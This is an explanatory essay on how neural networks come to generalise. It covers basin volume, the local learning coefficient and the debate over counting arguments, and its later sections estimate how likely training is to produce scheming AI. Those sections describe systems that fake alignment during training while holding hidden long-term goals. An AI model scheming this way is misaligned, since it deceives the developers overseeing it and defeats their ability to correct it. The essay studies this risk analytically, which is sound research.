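Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection to such measurements in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a relu network, multiplying a hidden layer's incoming weights by 5 and dividing its outgoing weights by 5 changes the curvature of the loss without changing any output. In the earlier example f(x) = v·w·x, the points (1, 1) and (5, 0.2) compute the same function but have curvatures of 2 and about 25. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the loss's largest curvature in any direction as large as one likes.

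Plain volume has the same problem. Suppose the first layer has 100 weights and the second has 10. Doubling the first layer and halving the second maps a small region of good weights to another with 2⁹⁰ times the volume, and repeating this makes the volume grow without limit. Dinh and colleagues proved that the low-loss region around every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinite volume, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero.

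This seems to rule out raw curvature and plain volume as explanations of generalisation. It doesn't affect the function prior P(f), which is finite and already includes every rescaled version of a function. Local volume is partly affected. Measuring it under the initialisation distribution makes it finite, but it still depends on which rescaled version of the network one starts from. For example, (1, 1) and (5, 0.2) both lie on the curve v·w = 1, but a standard Gaussian is about 100,000 times as dense at the first point as at the second, and straight lines from the two points reach different parts of the curve.

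Huang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by adjusting for the size of each filter's weights. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* argues that other rescalings, such as those of single neurons, can still change such measures. The problem is probably mild for networks trained in the same way, because their weights should have similar scales. It is more worrying for poisoned networks, whose training uses a different loss.

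### Which volume hypothesis?

Scherlis and Belrose find results that broadly support the volume hypothesis, but they reject its strongest form, the claim that training draws samples from the Bayesian posterior. Gradient descent with suitable added noise, known as Langevin dynamics, does eventually sample from the posterior, but it would take unrealistically long.

Plain gradient descent also fails to match the posterior distribution within a single valley. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the starting weights are standard Gaussians. A posterior proportional to the prior times e^(−loss) then has standard deviations of about 0.10 and 0.71 in those directions. Under gradient descent, the spread in each direction shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to the curvature. By the time the spread has fallen by about 10% in the shallow direction, it has fallen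 by a factor of more than 20,000 in the steep one. Adding noise of equal strength in all directions could correct this, but SGD's noise tends to be stronger in steep directions.

Scherlis and Belrose therefore endorse a claim about different valleys, which they call the basin volume hypothesis. Training may distribute weights unfairly within a low-loss region, but the total probability that it ends in that region is proportional to the prior probability of the surrounding neighbourhood. They also endorse a looser version. For any two low-loss regions A and B,

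log [P(training ends in A)/P(training ends in B)] = log [prior(A)/prior(B)] + log [density ratio],

where the density ratio compares how much training has raised the average probability density in A and in B. The equation is true by definition. The hypothesis is that, for suitable regions, the prior term is still the larger of the two at the end of training.

If so, the prior determines which region is more likely, but not by how much. A region could have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times the prior probability of another and lose a factor of 10⁹⁹⁹ to the density term, leaving odds of only 10 to 1. The experiments estimated volumes, not how often training reaches each region, so they don't test either version directly. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the prior probability of all the starting weights that lead to a given trained behaviour. This would almost exactly equal the probability that training produces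 that behaviour.

It may also be hard to say where one valley ends and another begins. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) conjectures that the low-loss weights for a full dataset form one connected region. Repeated searches found low-loss paths between independently trained networks, which supports the conjecture but does not prove it.

### The local learning coefficient

In singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within a tolerance c of the minimum loss is roughly proportional to c^λ when c is small. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls the exponent λ the local learning coefficient. Halving c divides the volume by about 2^λ, so a minimum with a smaller λ keeps more of its volume.

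For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the number of weights. Networks usually have lower values because their weights can change in some directions without changing the outputs. In f(x) = v·w·x, the exact fits to f(1) = 1 form a curve, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. The zero function also has λ = 1/2, but Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, shows that the volume for a loss of this form has an extra factor of log(1/c) because the loss is zero along two crossing lines. This factor is why the zero function's advantage over f(x) = x grew slowly without limit as the tolerance shrank.

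The rescaling objection also does not apply to the exponent λ. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes near a point by a bounded factor, which leaves λ unchanged.

With n training examples, the posterior weights each setting by e^(−n × loss), so most of the probability near a minimum lies where the loss is within about 1/n of it. The volume there is proportional to n^(−λ). If the minimum has training loss L, the negative logarithm of its neighbourhood's posterior probability is therefore approximately

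nL + λ log n,

up to a constant and smaller terms.

Suppose two solutions have equal loss, one with λ = 10 and the other with λ = 12, and there are 10,000 examples. Leaving constants aside, the posterior favours the first by 10,000² = 10⁸ to 1. If the second instead has a loss lower by 0.001, its better fit multiplies its posterior weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but the first is still favoured by about 4,500 to 1. The second becomes favoured at around 20,000 examples, because n × 0.001 grows faster than 2 log n. So λ matters mainly when comparing solutions that fit almost equally well.

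The constants may matter a lot in a large network. They include the overall size of each neighbourhood, and the volumes that Huang and colleagues compared differed by thousands of orders of magnitude, which is far more than a factor of 10⁸. Differences in λ could also be much larger than 2, but the formula does not give the number of examples at which they start to outweigh the constants.

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by running noisy gradient descent around a trained network, with a penalty for moving away from it, and measuring how far the average loss rises. The method was accurate for linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true λ is known. By contrast, Scherlis and Belrose's volumes for Pythia shrank with an exponent of half the number of weights, as they would if the network had no flat directions. They attribute this to their use of KL divergence or a Gaussian measure.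 Their sampling method may also contribute, because the divergence starts out growing as the square of the distance along almost any straight line, so every sampled radius shrinks as √c, whatever the true exponent is.

A small λ means that a particular model can implement a solution easily, not that the solution is simple in general. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w that computes w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The table has λ = 1/16 and the identity function has λ = 1/2, so the model is biased towards the table.

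### From the posterior to SGD

Watanabe's theorem applies in the limit of many independent examples. It assumes that the prior is positive near the solutions, that all the best-fitting weights make the same predictions on the data distribution, and that the log-likelihood is an analytic function of the weights, which is not generally true of ReLU networks. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable their conditions are for real data.

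Even if all this holds, the theorem covers only Bayesian learning. The posterior depends on the volumes of all neighbourhoods at once, whereas SGD follows a single path and is unaffected by regions it never visits. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to SGD as only conjectured. Levine lists this link as an open problem, even for linear networks with several layers. One difficulty is that training pauses near saddle points, where the loss can still fall in some directions and the usual definition of λ does not apply.

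Some experimental evidence links λ to generalisation. When Lau and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) found that λ tracks the onset of generalisation in networks that memorise first and generalise later. These are correlations, and a training method could lower λ and improve generalisation without choosing solutions by their posterior probability.

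Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, proposes a mechanism by which noise moves the weights towards smaller λ. For example, the loss x⁴y² is zero on the lines x = 0 and y = 0. Away from the crossing, λ is 1/4 on x = 0 and 1/2 on y = 0. Suppose gradient descent with constant noise starts on y = 0. The noise repeatedly moves y away from zero, which raises the loss less when x is small, so on average the gradient pushes x towards zero. This push strengthens near the crossing, and in the limit of small steps the weights should move onto x = 0 and stay there. Larsson derives a similar drift for general analytic losses, but does not prove that the dynamics converge to the limiting process.

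The analysis assumes equally strong noise in all directions, which is a serious restriction. With squared error, SGD's batch noise disappears at an exact fit, and the drift would disappear with it. The process also moves only through connected exact fits, so it cannot assign relative weights to distant solutions as the posterior does.

Another approach applies the Bayesian theory only locally. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the surroundings of each point on the training path as a small Bayesian model, with a Gaussian prior centred on that point. This is a reasonable way to study a network that SGD has already found, but it leaves out the probability that SGD finds that network.

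Levine points out that two internal mechanisms can agree on all data that resembles the training set but disagree on other data. In the Bayesian setting, the mechanism with the smaller λ gets more posterior weight, but the theory doesn't imply that this is the mechanism the developers intended.

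## What to count: functions, programs or weights

In a counting argument, we need a probability for each item counted to get from "more items have this property" to "this property is probable". People who make these arguments usually give every item the same probability, often without saying what the items are.

### The principle of indifference

The usual justification is the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities should get equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any of them. This often seems sensible. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming prompted much of this debate, gives the example of a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. If we know nothing else about one resident, Mortimer Snodgrass, a probability of about 1 in 1,000 that he is the murderer seems right, and that is hard to justify without something like the principle.

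Counting gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope use the example of a die. Treating the six faces as equally likely gives the right answer. Treating all orientations in space as equally likely implies that the die will almost always come to rest balanced on a corner, and treating "six" and "not six" as equally likely implies a six half the time. The six-way division works because people make dice to land on each face equally often.

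The best-known example is a paradox named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone chooses a chord of the circle at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three reasonable ways to choose the chord.

- Pick two endpoints at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
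- Pick a radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than halfway out, so the probability is 1/2.
- Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

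All three methods choose from the same chords but weight them differently. If the midpoint is uniform over the disc, for example, its distance from the centre is not uniform, because there is more area farther out. Each answer is correct for its own method, so "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a method.

Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether, and say that most philosophers do too. They also discuss a compromise by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply the principle only to the more fundamental of two variables. If X explains Y, he would derive the probabilities for Y from those for X. Belrose and Pope don't accept this either, but for networks it would favour assigning probabilities to the weights first, because the weights determine the function. Nobody needs the principle for the initial weights, though, because a programmer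 chooses their distribution.

### Functions

Belrose and Pope's main argument, published in February 2024, is a parody. In the parody, networks that generalise have to compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore supposed to be more networks that overfit, so training should produce one.

Their example is a task from a 2022 study by Caballero and colleagues, in which a network learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000² = 10⁸ possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of these sums to each problem, so there are

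19,999^(10⁸) ≈ 1.1 × 10^430,100,828

functions. The training set has 992 problems. Fixing the answers to these leaves about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions, all with perfect training accuracy. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these with more than 50% test accuracy is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. With logarithms, it comes to roughly 1 in 10^(1.85 × 10⁸). Yet networks trained on this task do generalise.

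The count gives such a bad prediction because giving every function equal weight makes learning impossible, as it did for the threshold unit. Among the functions that fit the training data, equally many give each of the 19,999 possible answers to any problem outside the training set. The correct answer therefore has probability 1/19,999 whatever the training data were, so even having the answer to 1,234 + 5,678 would not help with 5,678 + 1,234. A typical fitting function gets about 5,000 of the remaining 99,999,008 problems right, the same as guessing would.

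The parody has a gap, though probably not a serious one. Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD does not sample uniformly from the functions a network can represent, but their figures cover all functions. Writing down one of these takes about 179 megabytes. A network with ten million 32-bit weights takes up only 40 megabytes, so all the possible settings of its weights can produce at most a tiny fraction of these functions. A uniform draw from the functions the network can compute would probably still generalise badly, since much smaller networks can fit tens of thousands of random labels, but the arithmetic alone doesn't prove this.

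The parody is a strong objection to giving every function equal probability, but a weaker objection to counting arguments in general, because one could count programs or weights instead.

### Programs

One alternative is to count programs. Suppose a universal computer reads its program from a tape, and a fair coin decides each bit on the tape. The computer stops reading when it has a complete program, so no complete program can be the beginning of another. It then runs a particular program of L bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ, the chance that the first L coin flips come out right. The probability that it computes a function f is

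M(f) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over all programs p that compute f. This is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The shortest program for f contributes the largest term, so functions with short programs get a high probability.

Counting tapes gives the same result. Among all tapes of N bits, 2^(N−L) begin with a given program of L bits, because the remaining N − L bits, which the computer never reads, can be anything. If every tape is equally likely, a program ten bits shorter than another is 1,024 times as likely.

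For the addition task, suppose the general rule for adding takes 1,000 bits. A program that memorises the training set has to store 992 answers at about 14.3 bits each, or 14,173 bits in total, even if it needs no other instructions. Of the tapes of 100,000 bits, 2^99,000 begin with the rule and 2^85,827 begin with the stored answers. The second figure already includes every way of answering the other problems, because the bits that specify those answers come later on the same tape. Memorising programs therefore gain no advantage from being free to give any answer on new inputs, and the tapes that begin with the rule outnumber those that begin with the stored answers by 2^13,173 to 1.

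Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose earlier talk on deceptive AI had used a counting argument, replied to Belrose and Pope with an example. He imagined someone fitting points that lie on a line, who argues that there is only one way to implement a line but countless ways to memorise the points. Hubinger said there are also a huge number of ways to implement a line, because one can take the simplest program for it and add comments or other bits that do nothing. In his view, counting functions is never sound, and any framework that predicts overfitting is a bad one for neural networks. If he is right, the failure of the counting argument for overfitting is no evidence against arguments that count algorithms.

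Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, also thought the parody missed its target. He pointed out that people who make these arguments usually talk about bits and complexity, which suggests that they never meant to count functions. But he found the written versions, including Hubinger's talk, very hand-wavy.

Hubinger's talk was ambiguous about what "model space" meant. When asked, he said that he usually meant either the space of weights or the space of functions, and that the mapping between them was close to one-to-one. Experiments show that it is not, because random networks produce some functions again and again.

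One of Belrose's two objections to counting programs was that the universal prior doesn't apply indifference at all, because it builds in an exponentially strong preference for short programs. Hubinger replied that it assumes only that each bit on the tape is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference follows from this. Both descriptions are accurate, as with Bertrand's chords, because the distribution is uniform over tapes and very uneven over programs. Calling it indifferent therefore doesn't settle whether it is the right prior.

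The prior also depends on the choice of computer. One could design a computer with a very short instruction for "give these 992 stored answers, and 0 for everything else". But to reverse the result for addition, the design would have to favour memorising by more than 13,000 bits, which would be hard to do by accident. In closer comparisons, the choice of computer could easily change the result.

Belrose also objected that nothing shows that any of this applies to neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger answered that he had used the universal prior only to show what a consistent counting argument looks like. For networks he would use something more realistic, such as a prior over circuits or over algorithms of fixed size. Belrose considered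 these priors equally irrelevant.

Some evidence suggests that the idea carries over. In the guarantee that Buzaglo and colleagues proved, the weights leading into unused hidden units can take any value, like the unread bits on a tape. Random networks in ordinary regimes also favour compressible functions. But a randomly initialised transformer is extremely unlikely to compute the function that returns the first bit of a long input, although a very short program can compute it. So program length is a useful rough guide to what networks favour, but it can be badly wrong about a particular function.

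### Weights

Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had commented on a draft of the parody, said its error was to count functions instead of parameterisations (settings of the weights). Turner thinks a repaired counting argument would have to compare the volumes of weight space with and without the property in question, accounting for the network's internal symmetries. This would be much harder than counting functions.

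Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake. He said his own arguments had always been about parameterisations, and he was happy to count over weight space, but he didn't think anyone understands it well enough to do this effectively. Turner asked how the earlier arguments could have been about parameterisations if nobody knows how to count them. Hubinger answered that he uses the most realistic prior he can reason about, such as a circuit prior, as a substitute.

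The substitute matters because intuitions based on the number of functions can be completely wrong about the number of weight settings. In the earlier network with seven binary inputs, a function's probability is roughly 1/(88.7 × rank). The most frequent function is therefore about a thousand times as probable as the million functions just after the first billion, which have a combined probability of about 0.001%. Belrose made the general point that a claim about which kind of network has more weight settings is empirical and could easily turn out to be false.

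Counting weights doesn't remove the need to choose a distribution either. On a computer, each weight is usually one of about four billion 32-bit numbers, so one could in principle count every setting. But these numbers are unevenly spaced. There are as many between 1/4 and 1/2 as between 1,024 and 2,048, and about half of the positive ones are greater than 1. Counting them equally would make a weight of a billion as likely as a weight of a billionth. Real starting weights are distributed very differently. If they come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02, for example, practically none are greater than 1.

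Belrose thinks the correct measure is the distribution that programmers use to draw the starting weights. For questions about functions, this distribution gives the function prior P(f). It requires no assumption of indifference, so Belrose wouldn't call an argument that uses it a counting argument, but grants that this could be a matter of terminology.

Using the initialisation distribution as the prior is well motivated, because every training run starts with a random draw from it. But people care about trained networks, and using this distribution to predict them requires the further claim that training roughly preserves the relative probabilities the prior assigns to functions. The evidence for that claim is mixed.

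### Counting and simplicity

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, argued in a comment on the parody that counting arguments and simplicity arguments are roughly equivalent under any sensible prior over strings of bits, because shorter specifications leave more bits free. His example is a program that contains a goal written in words. The counting argument is that far more programs have the form "The goal is AARDVARK", "The goal is ABACUS" and so on than have the goal "helpfulness". The simplicity argument is that "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and if the program ends there, random bits left in memory fill in the rest.

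This is exactly right for random bits. Suppose naming "helpfulness" takes 20 more bits after "The goal is". Of all the strings with that opening, one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, continues with those 20 bits. Counting strings and weighting by length give the same figure.

But the figure depends on the code, not on the number of other goals. In a language that gives "helpfulness" a one-bit codeword, half of the random strings decode to it, however many other goals the dictionary contains. Expanding the dictionary from a million entries to a billion would only split the other half among more goals. So knowing that there are many other goals isn't enough to show that "helpfulness" is unlikely. One also needs to know that its codeword is long, which is a claim about the prior.

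A reviewer of the post raised the same difficulty by asking what counting adds once simplicity determines the weights. The reviewer's example is a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible value for the coin's bias is wrong, but that doesn't imply that a guess near 0.6 is wrong. If all values were equally probable before the flips, the true value now has about a 95% chance of being between 0.57 and 0.63, even though 94% of the possible values are outside that range.

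Another commenter replied that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their relative probabilities. This is correct, and it limits the reviewer's point. A group's total probability is the number of its members times their average probability, so a larger group can sometimes be more likely even if its members are less probable on average. In the seven-input network, for example, most of the probability belongs to functions that are individually negligible but extremely numerous. Counting therefore matters, but it can't show which group is more likely without the average probabilities.

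The commenter also defended a more careful version of the argument, in which the conclusion holds under every measure that seems reasonable. This version can work without choosing a single measure. In Bertrand's problem, all three methods give a probability of at most one half that the chord is longer than a side. But the conclusion depends on which measures are included. If someone chose midpoints only near the centre, the chord would always be longer. Many people also once thought it obvious that models with more parameters than data points would overfit, and they were wrong about large networks. Agreement between a few measures that people find natural is weak evidence unless at least one of them resembles what training does.

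Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and in what sense SGD selects for it. Hubinger measures it by the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm. Belrose and Pope object that if likely hypotheses get short descriptions by definition, then "simple" just means "likely", and intuitions about what is simple are no guide to which hypotheses are likely.

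Their second parody is that overfitting should be simpler than generalising, because an overfitting network could compute something very simple outside the training set, such as a constant, while a network that generalises has to do something complicated there. This is less convincing than the parody about counting, because it covers only the function's behaviour outside the training set. As Carlsmith replied, it doesn't seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to something quite different. In the addition task, a program that outputs 0 on every new problem still has to store the 992 training answers, which takes over 14,000 bits. A prior over whole programs would favour the rule for addition.

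### Where they still disagree

Part of this dispute is about terminology. Belrose uses "counting argument" for an inference that relies on indifference, so an argument that weights networks by the initialisation distribution doesn't qualify. Hubinger uses it for any comparison of how much probability different kinds of algorithm have under some prior. Belrose, Turner and Hubinger agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. All three reject assigning equal probability to every function, and accept that the distribution over a network's weights would be a better basis.

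Hubinger and Belrose still disagree about what to do while nobody can calculate the relevant probabilities. Hubinger thinks an idealised prior over programs or circuits captures enough of how networks generalise to be informative. Belrose thinks its differences from gradient descent make it worthless as evidence, and that having no formalism is better than having an obviously wrong one. Hubinger's approach does well on the question of whether networks memorise or generalise, since program length gives the right answer for addition by a huge margin. This is a fairly easy test, though, because the alternative is a table of 992 unrelated entries. It is little guide to cases where two short algorithms agree on all the training data, because small differences between priors may then reverse the result.

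Carlsmith disagrees with Belrose and Pope about how to reason under ignorance. Replying to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he argues that it might have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before there was evidence about SGD. On this view, a method for reasoning under ignorance will sometimes favour false hypotheses, and one failure is not enough to discredit it. Belrose and Pope would respond that such a method gives no definite answer until someone chooses which possibilities to count. Carlsmith agrees that evidence about what SGD actually tends to find, where it exists, should quickly outweigh any initial count.

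One proposal in the exchange would rely on neither idealised programs nor ignorance. When Hubinger asked for the most realistic prior that one can still reason about, Belrose suggested the neural network Gaussian process, with the tangent kernel to represent training, and challenged him to build a counting argument on it. Hubinger said this was exactly the sort of counting argument he likes, but warned that it is hard to connect such low-level descriptions to high-level properties like deception. The Gaussian process gives probabilities for outputs at a chosen list of inputs, so someone would first have to say which outputs count as deceptive.

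## Counting arguments about scheming AI

A schemer, as Carlsmith uses the word, is an AI system that behaves well in training for a strategic reason. It understands that it is in training and knows what earns reward. It has goals that extend beyond the current episode, which is roughly the period over which training rewards the consequences of an action. It also expects that high reward now will bring more power later, for itself or for other AI systems. In training, such a system could behave exactly like one that shares its developers' aims. Both would then get the same training score, so inductive bias would determine which one training produces. Counting arguments are attempts to work out which one that bias favors.

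### Hubinger's three believers

Evan Hubinger presented an influential version of the counting argument in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He assumes that training is so varied and demanding that a system can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want. He then compares three kinds of system that meet this standard, using an analogy in which God wants people to follow the Bible.

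In this analogy, Jesus Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal all follow the Bible for different reasons, and each represents a kind of AI system that does what its developers want. Christ has the same values as God, and the corresponding system has the developers' objective built into it. Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and the corresponding system looks up what the developers want in its own knowledge of the world. Pascal expects to be punished if he disobeys, and the corresponding system wants something else but acts as the developers want.

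Hubinger counts one Christ, since there is only one way to have exactly God's values. There are several Luthers, because different copies and readings of the Bible would do equally well. There are far more Pascals, because a Pascal can have any long-term goal. It should therefore take fewer bits to specify a Pascal than a Christ or a Luther.

A second version of the argument compares the length of each system's code. Hubinger divides each system into a model of the world, a planning procedure and an objective. All three systems need the same world model and planner, so only the objective differs. Christ's objective has to spell out everything the developers want, and Luther's has to point to the right thing in every training situation. Pascal's can be the simplest long-term goal, such as making paperclips. As the developers' wishes become more complicated, Christ's and Luther's objectives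 get longer, but Pascal's doesn't.

Ryan Greenblatt objected that "only one Christ" is plainly wrong for weights, because many weight settings compute the same function. Reordering hidden units would multiply the number of settings in all three classes by about the same factor, so that alone would barely change their relative sizes. But the classes could also differ in how many weights can take any value without changing the function, and the talk doesn't estimate this.

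Hubinger does recognise that a strong preference for fast algorithms would count against scheming. A Pascal needs more computation than the others because it has to work out during each task that cooperating with training serves its goal. He doubts that successful training methods have such a preference, because in one set of translation experiments the smallest networks that could fit the training data had about the worst test performance.

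The talk also covers the possibility that the path of training matters. Early in training, a system might pursue a rough stand-in for the developers' objective, such as collecting gold coins in the current level of a game. If gradient descent extended this goal to collecting gold coins for all time, a system that understood its training would have a reason to do whatever earned reward. Hubinger thinks extending the goal is a shorter route to high reward than correcting it. *Scheming AIs* raises the serious difficulty that gradient descent has to make this change in tiny steps that each improve the reward, but Carlsmith does not consider it decisive.

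Hubinger's best guess is that training leads to deception by default, but he says it is unclear how many bits of advantage deception has over the alternative. If each bit doubles the odds, a 10-bit advantage makes deception about 1,000 times as likely. He thinks developers might overcome 10 bits with fairly modest changes to training, but 10,000 bits might require redesigning it.

### Carlsmith's two arguments

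Carlsmith compares schemers with three other kinds of system that get high reward. If training rewards collecting gold coins, these systems could value the coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. Each of these goals is fairly specific, whereas a schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, provided that it cared about them over a long enough period. Carlsmith's "strict counting argument" is that, other things equal, training should select a schemer because more of the possible high-reward systems are schemers.

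He explains this argument without endorsing it, and illustrates his reason in a footnote about restaurants. Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but he may well eat at a Mexican one if he prefers Mexican food. Someone who doesn't know his taste might reasonably divide their probability among cuisines rather than individual restaurants. Training could likewise favour a class of systems even if it has few members.

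Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids it. He admits this is not especially principled. The argument accounts for much of his probability of scheming, which is about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

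He is less convinced by the argument that training favors schemers because their goals are simpler. A capable system already has to understand what its developers want, so adopting that as a goal requires only a pointer to existing knowledge. If the system has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a pointer to any one of them needs at most 50 bits. At one weight per bit, that is 50 weights in a network of a trillion, or one in twenty billion.

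That makes the saving look negligible, but under a prior that halves with every extra bit, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The saving hardly matters if training favours simplicity only because it frees capacity for other uses, but it could decide the outcome if training approximately samples from a prior over programs. The same arithmetic can count against schemers. If strategic reasoning took 60 extra bits, it would cancel the 50-bit saving and leave odds of about 1,000 to 1 against scheming. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning probably matters more than the simpler goals.

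### Does a network have a slot for goals?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects both of Carlsmith's arguments because they rely on the principle of indifference. As a fallback for readers who accept Huemer's restricted version of the principle, Belrose and Pope argue that counting goals under that version requires believing that goals are more fundamental than behaviour.

Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the belief that a network has something like a slot that holds its goal and a general-purpose engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. Someone who holds this view can ask which of the possible goals training is likely to put there. Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, rather than having a slot for training to fill. On this view, people describe the resulting behaviour as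 pursuing a goal.

They argue that a separate slot would be inefficient, because an engine that can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for the current one. They also doubt that an explicit objective would govern the behaviour of a system that had one. Their example is a hospital system in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect that, given enough proposals, the system would find odd plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the room endlessly and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. The example is a good reason not to assume that a component labelled "objective" describes what the whole system does, but a planner that chooses among a language model's suggestions is only one possible design.

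Carlsmith replied that explicit goals clearly help to explain some human behaviour. People book flights to New York because they want to go there and see that a flight would get them there. If an AI system plans in a similar way, it is goal-directed enough for his purposes, whether or not it has a neat goal slot. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems had goals only in a looser sense. Greenblatt also had some sympathy with the criticism of goal slots, but pointed out that people do scheme, so the argument depends on there being a relevant difference between people and networks.

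Greenblatt suggested counting the quantities a network computes instead of conceivable goals. A capable network probably computes many predictions about long-term outcomes, but it needs only one computation that tracks reward almost exactly. A randomly chosen readout of its internal values would therefore be more likely to depend on long-term outcomes than to match reward. An advantage of this count is that researchers could look for these quantities in a real network. However, the argument assumes a goal slot, and it still needs a reason to think that training chooses goals the way a random readout would. Greenblatt thought that Hubinger was substantially wrong in practice but that his final estimate was perhaps only a factor of three off.

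Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument can't establish this figure, since removing a reason to expect something does not make it improbable. They also offer some evidence against scheming, such as networks' tendency to learn functions that change slowly with their inputs. A schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on noticing a subtle sign that it could misbehave undetected. But language models already reverse an answer when the word "not" is added to a question, so this tendency doesn't rule out sharp changes in general.

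Carlsmith thinks the success of ordinary generalisation could be evidence against scheming, if whatever makes training prefer networks that generalise also makes it avoid schemers. But a schemer may generalise well in the relevant sense, by pursuing the same goal during and after training. If that preference is for simplicity, Hubinger would say it favours schemers. One commenter on the essay found the counting argument weak but also considered 0.1% far too confident, because flawed rewards might directly encourage deception. This reason doesn't depend on counting.

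### The Gaussian process challenge

Belrose proposed the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) as a realistic prior, and Hubinger agreed that this was the kind of counting argument he likes. Belrose replied, "Then make an NNGP counting argument!", and said no such argument had appeared anywhere, including in Carlsmith's report.

In the report's notation, such an argument would have to estimate

P(scheming | S) = P(f schemes and fits S)/P(f fits S),

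where S is the training data. This takes a prior, a test that says which functions count as scheming, and the total prior probability of the functions on each side of the test. It also takes a reason to believe that training follows the resulting posterior.

The Gaussian process supplies the prior, and a small version of the calculation is easy. We can use the earlier network with one wide layer of relu units, treat positive outputs as good behaviour and negative outputs as bad, and assume that the network behaves well on its only training input. At a new input 60 degrees away, where bad behaviour would succeed, the probability of bad behaviour is 29%. If the new input is only 10 degrees away, the probability is 5.5%.

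These probabilities do come from a real network prior, but they aren't probabilities of scheming, because they also count every function that simply makes a mistake on the new input. A better test would use many inputs, and would require good behaviour wherever overseers could catch bad behaviour and bad behaviour everywhere else. The Gaussian process assigns a probability to that pattern too, but its kernel measures how similarly random networks treat two inputs, which may have little to do with whether an overseer is watching.

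In principle, a network's outputs on a long enough list of inputs might be enough to tell whether it is a schemer. Belrose and Pope say that an agent's goal can't change without changing its behaviour in some possible situation. If so, two networks that compute the same function on all inputs have the same goals, and a prior over functions is enough to determine how likely scheming is. Hubinger prefers to count algorithms rather than functions. Belrose suspects that this presupposes objective facts about which algorithm a network implements, and doesn't believe there are any. Even on Belrose's view, someone would have to list the situations in which a system could really gain power, and say which responses in each would reveal a schemer.

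The total probability of each group of functions matters more than the number of functions in it. As an invented example, suppose a million scheming functions and ten others fit the training data, and the average scheming function has prior probability 10⁻³⁰.

| Average probability of a non-scheming function | Total for scheming | Total for the others | Posterior probability of scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
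| 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²⁹ | 99.999% |
| 10⁻²⁶ | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²⁵ | 91% |
| 10⁻²³ | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²² | 1% |

Every row has a hundred thousand schemers for each non-schemer, yet the probability of getting a schemer ranges from near certainty to 1%. Training may also depart from the posterior. If it could shift the odds by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, the probability could be anywhere from 1% to 99.99% in the second row, and from 0.001% to 91% in the third.

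Calculating the probability of scheming would require great precision. If deception has an advantage of 10 bits, the probability of avoiding it is about 0.1%. Belrose and Pope's 0.1% probability of scheming corresponds to an advantage of roughly 10 bits for not scheming. These positions are about 20 bits apart, whereas Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for a small language model, Pythia 31M, was about 1.2 billion bits. Many errors would affect schemers and non-schemers equally and cancel out, but the rest would have to be very small.

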